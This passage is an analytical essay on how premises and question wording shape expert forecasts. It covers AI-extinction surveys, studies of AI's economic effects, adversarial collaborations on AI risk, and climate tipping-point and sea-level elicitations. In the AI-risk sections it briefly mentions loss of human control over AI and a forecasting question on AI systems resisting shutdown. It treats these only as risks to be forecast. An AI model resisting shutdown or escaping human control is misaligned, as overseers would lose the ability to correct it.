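The comparison between the first two extinction questions is a much cleaner experiment. Each question went to a random group, stated no premise and used the same format. They differed only in the stated cause, which was "future AI advances" in the first and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the second. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction (deliberate misuse is another), so the second question should never get the higher answer. But its mean was 19.4%, compared with 16.2% for the broader question, and its median was twice as high. With 661 and 1,321 respondents, chance would produce a difference in means this large less than 1% of the time. The 2022 answers differed in the same direction, but those groups were too small to rule out chance.

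One explanation, from support theory, is that naming a specific cause may bring to mind risks that "AI advances" does not. Another is that the phrase "human inability to control" can sound as if the inability were already a fact. Suppose every respondent thinks there is a 30% chance that people will be unable to control advanced AI, and a 40% chance that this would then cause extinction. The intended answer is 12%, but a respondent who takes the inability for granted will say 40%. If one in nine did this, the mean would rise by about three points, roughly the difference between the two groups.

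Dividing the second mean by the first should give the share of AI extinction risk that comes from losing control, but the result is 120%. Clarke and colleagues asked about such shares directly in a 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then asked which of several scenarios had occurred. A respondent who assumes a catastrophe and divides the probability among its possible causes is much less likely to give one cause more than 100%.

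However, the answers don't indicate how likely a catastrophe is. Two researchers who put the risk at 50% and 0.1% could divide it among the scenarios in the same way. If a researcher gives one scenario a 20% share and thinks an AI catastrophe is 5% likely, her probability for that scenario is only 1%.

In summarizing its surveys, AI Impacts argues that if some groups put at least 5% on extinction within 100 years, or from loss of control, then researchers as a whole must put at least 5% on extinction from AI at any time and from any cause. This would follow if respondents were coherent, but those asked the broader question gave a lower median than those asked the narrower one, so answers to a narrow question are not a safe guide to answers to a broad one. The 5% from the question about long-run impact isn't a lower limit either, because that question assumes HLMI. A researcher who thinks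 HLMI has an even chance of ever existing could give that answer and put the total risk at 2.5%. The best evidence for the 5% figure, which the press has often quoted, is therefore the broad extinction question, which 1,321 people answered.

### Percentages and odds

A survey of the public produced a far larger effect than any of these. Karger and colleagues (2023), who ran a forecasting tournament on existential risks, also asked 912 college graduates how likely humans were to go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of people from the same sample, they first gave ten examples of probabilities written as odds, including:

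- 1 in 2 that a coin lands tails
- 1 in 300,000 that a person dies from lightning
- 1 in 10 million that a random newborn becomes a US president.

When people were asked to give the probability of human extinction as "1 in X", the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

Because the examples and the format changed together, it isn't clear which caused the difference in answers. The presidential example is close enough to the median answer that people may have used it as a starting point. Percentages could have pushed answers in the other direction by making people think of whole numbers between 1 and 99. Neither version stated a premise. A survey that asked its conditional question in percentages and its unconditional question in odds could therefore find a very large difference that had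 nothing to do with the premise.

AI Impacts doubts that its respondents say 5% when they mean a tiny probability. It argues that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that many researchers gave figures well above 5%. The first argument is not very strong, since the college graduates' median was also 5% before they saw the odds. A better argument is that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. If exposure to other small risks brought estimates down, those who had thought a lot should have given lower figures. However, people who are already worried about AI are also more likely to think about it. Giving a random half of AI researchers the version with odds would test this.

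### Where the premises came from

The two main premises in the AI Impacts surveys predate the first survey by at least four years. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a questionnaire they sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, of whom 170 replied. They used the same wording about science continuing undisrupted when they asked when HLMI would exist. When they asked about its impact, they also told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, and offered the same five outcomes.

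An earlier survey by Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) used the phrase "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Müller and Bostrom's premise excludes more possible futures. For example, a long economic depression could be a major disruption to science without being a global catastrophe. Müller and Bostrom wanted their results to be comparable with earlier ones, but the same respondent may exclude different futures under the two premises.

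The meaning of HLMI has also changed. In 2012 it was a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is much less demanding than the AI Impacts definition. Respondents to both surveys had to suppose that "HLMI" will exist, but those in the second had to imagine a much more capable technology. This makes it hard to interpret the fall in the mean probability of extremely bad outcomes, from 18% in the first survey to 9% in 2023. Differences in who answered could also explain the fall on their own. In the first survey, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a mean of 24%, while a group of highly cited AI researchers gave 8%.

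Researchers can also add a condition when they process the answers. Respondents to the first survey could tick a box marked "never" instead of naming a year, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. When asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 90% chance of existing, 28 people, about one in six, ticked the box. The published median of 2075 therefore covers only people who thought the chance of HLMI would ever reach 90%. In 2023, AI Impacts counted "never" as 100 million years, which keeps the sceptics in the combined forecast.

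A premise can also change between the questionnaire and the write-up. Müller and Bostrom report the five outcomes under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", although they had asked about HLMI. Their respondents distinguished between the two. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within 30 years.

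### Newer surveys

AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Its questions have stayed almost identical from one survey to the next. Keeping the premises fixed makes changes in opinion easier to see, but it also preserves the problems described above. Even if HLMI forecasts move earlier, they are still conditional on science continuing undisrupted.

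Other surveys in 2026 ask about more concrete events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey launched in April. One question asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, as measured by the testing organisation METR. The median date was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The question avoids the "feasibility" condition in the definition of HLMI because a published test result will settle it. But it covers far less than HLMI, so its answers can't be used as forecasts of when machines will do all human work.

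Premises matter for questions about policy too. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two results can show a change of opinion only if both groups of researchers had the same kind of slowdown in mind. The 2023 question told respondents to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", so they didn't have to worry that reckless developers would overtake careful ones. A researcher could welcome a slowdown on that assumption but oppose one that applied only to her own country.

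## AI studies that collect conditional and unconditional forecasts together

The AI Impacts surveys used different formats for their conditional and unconditional questions about AI risk, which makes the answers hard to compare. Researchers can learn more by asking the same people for both kinds of forecast and for the probability of each premise, because a coherent person's answers constrain one another. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected all of these forecasts for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

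### Economic growth under three scenarios

Between October 2025 and February 2026, 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public completed the survey. It took them eight hours on average. They forecast economic growth, employment and inequality, first all things considered and then under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030:

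- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from people.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs of up to five days, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can do chores in any home in the world.

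The scenarios describe what AI can do and leave open how widely people use it. An economist could therefore accept the rapid scenario and still expect regulation or slow adoption to limit its effects. These were the median forecasts of annual growth from 2025 to 2030:

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
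| Slow scenario | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Moderate scenario | 2.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| Rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. If overall growth is 2.5% and growth in the rapid scenario is 3.3%, the law of total probability implies that growth in the other two scenarios averages about 2.4%. The economists' forecasts for those two scenarios average 2.3%, so their answers are closely consistent.

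These figures didn't have to fit the law this closely, because it applies to one person's mean forecast and they are medians of many people's median forecasts. Suppose an economist thinks rapid AI progress is 14% likely and expects growth of around 10% if it happens. Otherwise she expects 2.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Her mean forecast is 3.5%, but her median is only about 2.7%, because the median hardly depends on how high growth would be in the rapid scenario. A modest unconditional median is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks advanced AI would have little effect on growth.

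The unconditional forecast also isn't a forecast for a world without AI. Karger and colleagues use nine government and private forecasts for comparison. Eight of them put growth between 1.9% and 2.1%, close to the economists' figure for the slow scenario.

One easily quoted result, a loss of about 10 million jobs to AI by 2050, is conditional on the rapid scenario. In that scenario, the median economist expects 55.0% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 59.2% in the slow scenario. The difference of 4.2 points is about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which Karger and colleagues round down. Replacing the rapid-scenario forecast with economists' unconditional forecast of 58.3% reduces the loss to 2.4 million. Karger and colleagues accept that worlds with rapid and slow progress would differ in other ways too, so neither number isolates the effect of AI.

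### What economists disagree about

Economists might disagree about growth because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. Karger and colleagues break down the variance of the forecasts (the average squared distance from the mean) and conclude that the disagreement is about the effects rather than the systems. They quote Tom Cunningham, who concluded the opposite in 2025, that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

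Imagine picking a scenario at random according to its probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's forecast for the scenario. The result could vary for four reasons:

| Source of variation in growth to 2030 | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
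| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Most of the variation comes from individual economists' own stated uncertainty. Nearly all of the variation that comes from disagreement between economists is about what happens within a scenario.

Economists disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario less than a 7% chance, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts because, as a group, they expect growth to be only about 0.9 percentage points higher with rapid progress than without it. If one economist thinks rapid progress is 10% likely and another thinks 30%, their growth forecasts should differ by only about 0.2 points.

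A group that expected more from advanced AI could easily produce the opposite result. Karger and colleagues give an example with two forecasters. One expects 8% growth in the rapid scenario and thinks that scenario is 40% likely, while the other expects 6% growth and thinks it is 10% likely. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. Disagreement about the scenarios' probabilities then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement within scenarios for only 3%.

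The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues asked for a range of growth rates only for the unconditional and rapid forecasts, and derived one combined distribution for the slow and moderate scenarios. But economists differ most on the probability of the slow scenario, which a quarter of them put below 17% and a quarter at 60% or above. This probably doesn't change the conclusion. If the slow scenario's share of the combined pair has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across economists, and moderate progress adds 0.6 percentage points of growth, the effect is only about 1% of the total variance.

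A simpler comparison also supports Karger and colleagues. Economists who thought rapid progress relatively likely expected it to bring growth of 3.3%, while the others expected 3.5%. The differences are much larger when economists are grouped by the economic effects they expected. The roughly one quarter who expected growth of at least 5% in the rapid scenario gave a median forecast of 46.6% for labour force participation in that scenario in 2050, compared with 58.0% for the rest.

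It is harder to know whether respondents had the same AI in mind. Two economists may both suppose "rapid progress" but imagine systems of very different ability, so their disagreement about AI would look like disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect is small, because respondents who explained how they departed from the descriptions mostly departed in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate, where some people expect AI far beyond the rapid scenario.

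### The same questions in a second panel

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers monthly surveys about AI, received a shorter version of the questionnaire. These were the medians for economists in the two studies:

| | Main survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the slow scenario | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of the rapid scenario | 10% | 20% |
| Growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario | 3.3% | 3.0% |
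| Growth to 2030, all things considered | 2.5% | 2.5% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely as the other panel did, but the two panels' unconditional growth forecasts were the same. These forecasts can still be consistent. If rapid progress adds 0.9 percentage points of growth, making it 10 percentage points more likely raises the unconditional forecast by less than 0.1 points, too little to show up when people give round numbers. The results illustrate how an unchanged unconditional forecast could hide a large change in expectations about AI, but they don't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the two panels had different members.

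### How many answers were coherent

If the three scenarios cover every possibility, an unconditional forecast has to lie between the lowest and highest conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues checked for violations of this rule and for six other signs of possible mistakes, such as growth forecasts above 30%. They emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers showed any of these signs and invited them to revise, but they didn't contact members of the public. Afterwards they excluded any forecasts that still fell outside the conditional range.

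They don't report how many answers raised a flag at first, but the sample sizes for their main charts give an idea of how many people had incoherent answers at the end:

| | Completed the survey | Left for growth | Left for labour force participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 60 |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 47 |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 34 |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 226 |

For growth, this removes 7% of the economists and 35% of the public. The comparison is unfair to the public, who had no opportunity to correct their mistakes.

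Together, the revisions and exclusions lowered every group's forecast of growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. The economists' figure fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. No group's unconditional forecast for 2030 moved by more than 0.1 percentage points. Incoherent answers therefore distorted the conditional forecasts slightly more than the unconditional ones.

Answers could pass these checks and still be far from coherent. One check compared the unconditional forecast with the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the respondent's own probabilities. According to the published formula, it flagged answers only if the difference was more than five times the unconditional forecast. Someone whose unconditional forecast was 2.5% growth would pass with a weighted average anywhere between −10% and 15%. The intended threshold may have been 5% of the unconditional forecast,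 which would be very strict.

The variance calculation was more demanding, because it also required the ranges to fit together. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 30% chance and expects it to bring 6% growth, but forecasts overall growth of 2.5% with a standard deviation of one point. Growth without rapid progress would then have to average 1%. The gap between 6% and 1% alone produces a standard deviation of at least 2.3 points, so no forecast for the other scenarios can make these answers consistent.

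Karger and colleagues had to drop 6% to 16% of economists' answers for this reason, depending on the question, and 22% to 42% of the public's. The economists' figures are from the paper's table, but its text gives 11% to 21%. Some of these failures may come from the curves the researchers fitted to people's answers. But people could also easily forget the rapid scenario when giving an overall range, which would make their unconditional forecasts too confident.

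### Does the slow scenario assume too much?

The forecasts also depend on which scenarios the researchers chose. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objects that even the slow scenario describes "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". Bouchard is criticizing LEAP, but Karger and colleagues use the same description. Bouchard would have had AI more or less stagnate in the lowest scenario, and worries that respondents treat the available options as a guide to what is reasonable.

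Connacher Murphy, an author of both studies, replied that respondents judge which scenario will match reality best, so a world with less progress than the slow scenario still counts as slow. Murphy added that more scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already come true. But Murphy agreed that the published results should mention the "best matching" condition. (LEAP's report also misdescribed the answers to this question as probabilities, which is a separate problem.)

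Murphy's reply works for the probabilities but less well for the conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues asked how likely each scenario was to be the one a panel of experts would most often pick as the best match. For growth, they asked for a forecast "assuming the slow AI progress scenario", which a respondent could reasonably take to mean that everything in the description has happened.

For example, an economist might see a 50% chance that AI stagnates, bringing growth of 1.6%, and a 50% chance that the slow scenario comes true as described, bringing 2.0%. Her unconditional forecast is then 1.8%. If she expects faster progress to bring more growth, this is lower than all three of her conditional forecasts. Karger and colleagues would therefore exclude her for incoherence, when all she did wrong was take the description of the slow scenario literally. Someone who expects AI to go well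 beyond the rapid scenario could also be excluded, because their unconditional forecast could be higher than all three of their conditional forecasts.

Offering three options may have affected the probabilities too. If economists lean towards equal probabilities, as Fox and Clemen's subjects did, someone who gives one-fifth of the weight to an equal split and the rest to their own belief would report 14% for rapid progress while believing about 9%. Respondents also saw the average answers from an earlier expert panel, which were 30% for slow, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. The economists' average for the moderate scenario was 47%, which could be a coincidence. Showing the earlier results to a random half of respondents would have shown whether they influenced the answers.

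By December 2026, AI had gone beyond parts of the slow scenario. Leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In the slow scenario, AI "rarely" finds new solutions to difficult problems, but in mathematics it now finds them more often than that.

Bouchard's objection therefore looks weak for intellectual work, although it may still hold for robots. The slow scenario includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, and Bouchard notes that Metaculus forecasters didn't expect robots roughly like these until mid-2032. The 39% probability that economists gave the slow scenario now looks out of date. Their forecast of growth under rapid progress is less dated, because news about what AI can do is much weaker evidence about how the economy would respond.

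### Conditional trees

Karger and colleagues wrote the premises themselves, whereas McCaslin and colleagues asked experts to suggest premises for their conditional trees. McCaslin's team interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, then named events that would change the estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Interviewers usually looked for increasingly strong signs of danger at three successive dates before 2100. They first used 2030, 2050 and 2070, but these dates didn't suit people who expected fast progress, so they started asking interviewees to propose their own. In the resulting trees, interviewees can judge later events on the assumption that earlier ones have happened.

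The resulting 75 questions have precise criteria. For example, the question about AI systems taking away people's rights counts as a yes if, by 2030, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, keep at least 5% of its voting-age citizens out of a national election, or do something similar.

Eight superforecasters then judged how likely the events were and how each would change their estimate of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues used the answers to calculate each question's value of information, which is how much a person can expect to change their mind on learning the answer. In its simplest form it is the average size of the change:

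P(event) × |estimate if it happens − current estimate| + P(no event) × |estimate if it doesn't − current estimate|

In an example from Rosenberg and colleagues, a person's 25% estimate would fall to 6.2% if a 20% likely event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The value of information is the expected size of the change, 20% × 18.8 + 80% × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points. An event that would raise the estimate to 90% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening is worth just 0.13 points. A forecasting question can therefore have little value even if the event would change the estimate greatly, because the event is so unlikely.

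McCaslin and colleagues report the measure as the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would remove. A standard way to calculate such a share uses entropy, which is zero when someone is certain and highest when they say 50%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

share removed = [H(current) − P(event) × H(if it happens) − P(no event) × H(if it doesn't)] ÷ H(current)

For the same person, this is (0.811 − 0.2 × 0.335 − 0.8 × 0.878) ÷ 0.811, or about 5%, so learning whether the event happens would be about one-twentieth as informative as learning whether AI causes a catastrophe.

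McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions from their interviews with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than every platform question. The best, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions. For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

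The comparison slightly favors the new method, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them rather than looking for signs of extinction risk. The superforecasters also had at most a minute for some forecasts, so their answers could easily exaggerate or understate how much an event would change their minds. In Zhao, Crupi and colleagues' election experiment, people who only supposed that a premise was true changed their estimates much less than people who learned that it was true.

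Large changes in forecasts can also be hard to interpret. Experts asked about AI taking away people's rights thought extinction was more than twice as likely if this happened than if it didn't. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI causing many deaths or a great deal of damage, people worried about AI said this would lower their estimate, mainly because governments might finally act. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also lead people to make AI safer. The size and even the direction of the change therefore depend on which disaster the question describes. Only four to six experts answered each question, so the difference could also be due to chance.

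### Looking for questions that would settle a disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues used similar questions in an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics read background material, discussed it and looked for events that would change their minds by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, but their views had barely converged. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited growing public and political attention to AI as the reason.

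One of the best questions was whether evaluators such as METR would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could operate autonomously and resist being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The law of total probability makes large reductions in disagreement hard to achieve. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25%, and would raise it to 35% if a certain event happened and lower it to 15% if it didn't. A sceptic stays close to zero either way. If both think the event is 50% likely, they should expect an average gap of 25 points afterwards, the same as now. If the sceptic instead thinks the event is only 10% likely, he expects an average gap of 17 points, because he thinks her forecast will probably fall to 15%. She still expects 25. Two people with coherent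 forecasts can both expect to move closer together after learning whether an event happened only if they disagree about how likely it is.

Good questions for this purpose are therefore those on which the two sides' predictions for the next few years differ. Rosenberg and colleagues' participants found few such questions, and most of the disagreement about 2100 didn't depend on anything they expected to see by 2030. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds.

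The groups' forecasts were much closer when the question covered the next thousand years and included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many of the sceptics thus expect advanced AI to be dangerous eventually, and their 0.12% forecast partly reflects how much they think can go wrong by 2100.

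## Climate elicitation under stated warming and emissions

Karger and colleagues asked the same economists how far AI would advance and how it would affect economic growth. Climate researchers usually separate such questions. How much carbon dioxide (CO2) people emit depends on governments, prices and inventions, while how an ice sheet responds to a given amount of warming depends on physics, so the two questions require different experts.

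Researchers can place the premise at several points on the path from policy to damage:

policy → emissions → CO2 in the air → warming → ice sheets and ocean currents

A premise further along the path from emissions to warming removes more uncertainty. An expert told only how much CO2 people will emit should give a wider range than one told to suppose 4 °C of warming, because the first expert must also judge how strongly the climate reacts to CO2.

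Climate modellers also have to choose what to hold fixed. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the scenarios for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Earlier rounds fixed the concentration of CO2 in the air. Most of the new model runs will start from emissions, so the results will also reflect uncertainty about how much CO2 the land and oceans absorb. The range of projections (results that hold only under a stated scenario) will probably widen as a result, even though scientists are no less certain than before.

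### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. For *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2007), Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues interviewed 12 leading climate scientists in 2004, generally for five to seven hours each. The interviewers asked for extreme values before best estimates to limit overconfidence.

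The experts considered two scenarios in which CO2 rises by 1% a year until it reaches either double or quadruple its pre-industrial level, producing 2.7 °C or 4 °C of warming by 2100. Their median estimates of how much the circulation would weaken by then ranged from 10% to 50% for doubling and from 10% to 70% for quadrupling. The estimates therefore varied more between experts than between scenarios.

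The experts then estimated the chance that a collapse would happen, or become inevitable, by 2100 for different amounts of warming since 2000:

| Warming by 2100 | Experts' probabilities of a collapse |
|---|---|
| 2 °C | Four gave at least 5% |
| 4 °C | Three gave at least 40% |
| 6 °C | Six gave at least 10%, including four who gave at least 50% and two who gave 90% |

The premise greatly changed the answers of the most worried experts, but it didn't affect the three who considered a collapse this century impossible. One other expert didn't answer.

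Each expert judged only the temperatures they considered possible for 2100. This avoids asking people about warming they think is impossible, but it means the answers for 6 °C come only from experts who thought such warming could happen.

Zickfeld and colleagues also checked whether each expert's answers were consistent. The quadrupling scenario leads to 4 °C of warming, so each expert had in effect judged a collapse at 4 °C twice. Nine experts were reasonably consistent. The other two had given rather low probabilities of a collapse by 2100 in the quadrupling scenario. This wasn't strictly a contradiction, because a collapse could be inevitable by 2100 without having happened yet. But when the researchers asked one of the two to explain, he couldn't readily reconstruct his thinking.

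At 1% a year, CO2 takes 70 years to double, so the two scenarios are identical until then and the experts' answers for that period should match. When they knew that CO2 would go on to quadruple, however, some experts drew a somewhat stronger weakening during those 70 years. Zickfeld and colleagues treat the difference as a measure of how imprecise the sketches were. Alternatively, the more alarming premise may have affected how the experts pictured the years before the scenarios diverged.

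For questions about the consequences of a collapse, the experts had to suppose instead that greenhouse gases stayed at their present levels and that something else, such as a large pulse of fresh water, stopped the circulation. In the earlier notation, these are questions about do(collapse). The experts' best estimates of the cooling in the worst-affected region ranged from 1 °C to 9 °C. If global warming caused the collapse, the cooling would combine with that warming, so these estimates aren't forecasts for Scandinavia in 2100.

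### Tipping points and ice sheets

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked about five large changes that warming could set off:

- a reorganisation of the Atlantic circulation
- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- a dieback of the Amazon rainforest
- a shift towards more persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific.

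In 2005 and 2006, 52 experts completed a questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities. They judged the events under three ranges of warming up to 2200. They could give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure. An expert who answers "10% to 60%" would pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the event happens, but would sell that bet only for 60 cents or more.

A third of the answers covered at least half of the scale from 0% to 100%. Kriegler and colleagues therefore concentrated on the lower probabilities, and used them to calculate a minimum chance of triggering at least one of the five events:

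| | Below 2 °C | 2 to 4 °C | Above 4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum chance, experts weighted equally | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| Minimum chance, most cautious weighting | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| Share of answers with a lower probability of zero | 71% | 33% | 10% |

The cautious weighting allows for the possibility that the less worried experts are the better ones. The 16% and 56% in the paper's abstract are lower limits, though a hurried reader could mistake them for best estimates. The matching upper limits were 100%, so the study is compatible with a far higher risk.

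The experts' ranges are wide partly because the premise itself covers a range of warming. An expert might be sure that an event has a 10% chance at 2 °C and a 50% chance at 4 °C. If asked about "2 to 4 °C", she could reasonably answer "10% to 50%", though this would make her look unsure.

The premise also stops in 2200, while an ice sheet can take many centuries to melt. Kriegler and colleagues left the experts to judge how temperatures would change after that. One expert thought the loss of the Greenland ice sheet would probably still be avoidable in 2200, however much the planet had warmed by then. Two experts who agree about the physics of ice could therefore give different answers because they have different expectations of what people will do after 2200. The temperature premise was meant to remove that kind of judgment.

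Kriegler and colleagues measure warming from 2000, but climate agreements measure it from pre-industrial times, which makes the same warming about 0.6 °C higher. Their "below 2 °C" therefore includes warming of up to about 2.6 °C above pre-industrial levels, which would miss the Paris Agreement's target of staying well below 2 °C.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, counted from pre-industrial times and asked about two temperatures. These are the combined estimates of how much the ice sheets will add to sea level by 2100:

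| Warming by 2100 | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5 °C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

The extra 3 °C roughly doubles both figures. But the 95th percentile at 2 °C is well above the median at 5 °C, so knowing future temperatures with certainty would still leave most of the uncertainty about ice.

The questions broke the problem into parts. One, quoted in the follow-up paper *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, was how much snowfall, meltwater and ice breaking off Greenland would each contribute to sea level after 5 °C of warming. The experts estimated a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each process. The researchers gave more weight to experts who did well on test questions.

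The ice sheets' contributions to sea-level rise may tend to be high together, for example if the conditions that speed up melting in Greenland also destabilise West Antarctica. Allowing for such links raised Bamber and colleagues' estimates by roughly 15%.

"Ice Sheet Contributions to Future Sea-Level Rise from Structured Expert Judgment" added glaciers and the expansion of warming seawater to the experts' ice-sheet estimates. For 5 °C of warming, it put the 95th percentile of total sea-level rise by 2100 above 2 metres, and it recommended that planners consider rises of that size. The experts weren't asked how likely 5 °C of warming was, so a planner can't tell from this figure how likely a 2-metre rise is.

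### The dispute over scenario probabilities

In 2000, the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that people have to know how likely dangerous warming is before they can respond to it. He argued that if scientists wouldn't supply probabilities, users would make up their own. He later compared such scenarios to telling policy-makers that a meteorite can destroy the Earth, which is useless to them without a probability.

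Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, which do not have probabilities of the kind that natural scientists estimate by repeating experiments, because history happens only once.

This argument goes too far if it is meant to rule out all probabilities. Nobody has repeatedly observed the Atlantic circulation collapse under modern conditions either, and experts can still say how likely they think a collapse is. The point about choice is more persuasive. A government deciding on its emissions shouldn't treat its own decision as something to forecast. A published probability could also change the outcome, much as the forecasts did in Boeken and colleagues' epidemic example, if governments did less to cut emissions after hearing that high emissions were unlikely.

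However, many users of scenarios have almost no influence on global emissions. A city that wants a sea wall to fail no more than once in a hundred years has to consider how likely very high seas are, and therefore how likely very high emissions are. The city has to treat other people's choices as part of an uncertain future. Schneider seems to be right about the city, while Grübler and Nakicenovic's point applies to governments negotiating a treaty.

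Schneider was also right about what users would do. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) cites work that treated every scenario as equally likely, and calls the approach problematic. Equal weighting makes the answer depend on how many scenarios of each type the designers happened to include. Three of the seven new scenarios explore low emissions, so equal weights would give a low-emissions future a 43% chance. Adding another low scenario would raise that chance to 50% without any change in the world.

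Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities because, they say, researchers don't widely share the necessary judgments. But they require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its chance of happening is not negligible, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between.

Even the judgment that a scenario is "plausible" is conditional. The scenarios assume that climate change does not damage the societies producing the emissions, because other researchers will use them to estimate that damage. This assumption matters most for the highest-emissions scenario, where an economy damaged by heat and floods might not keep burning as much fuel.

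### Estimating how likely the premises are

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, surveyed experts who build emission scenarios. They divided the possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and asked the experts to judge, for each of the 15 pairs, how much more likely one range was than the other. With this method, the experts didn't have to make their probabilities add up to 100%. In the first study, changing the boundaries between the ranges made no significant difference, but 38 people in three groups is too few to rule out the bias that Fox and Clemen found.

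The experts answered for a "baseline", in which climate policies would be "mild, at best", and in two of the studies also for a world with the Paris Agreement. These were the typical experts' median forecasts, in billions of tonnes of CO2 a year:

| Study | Experts | Baseline | Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, first group | 38 | 54 | Not asked |
| 2016, second group | 10 | 71 | 57 |
| 2017 | 18 | 68 | 46 |

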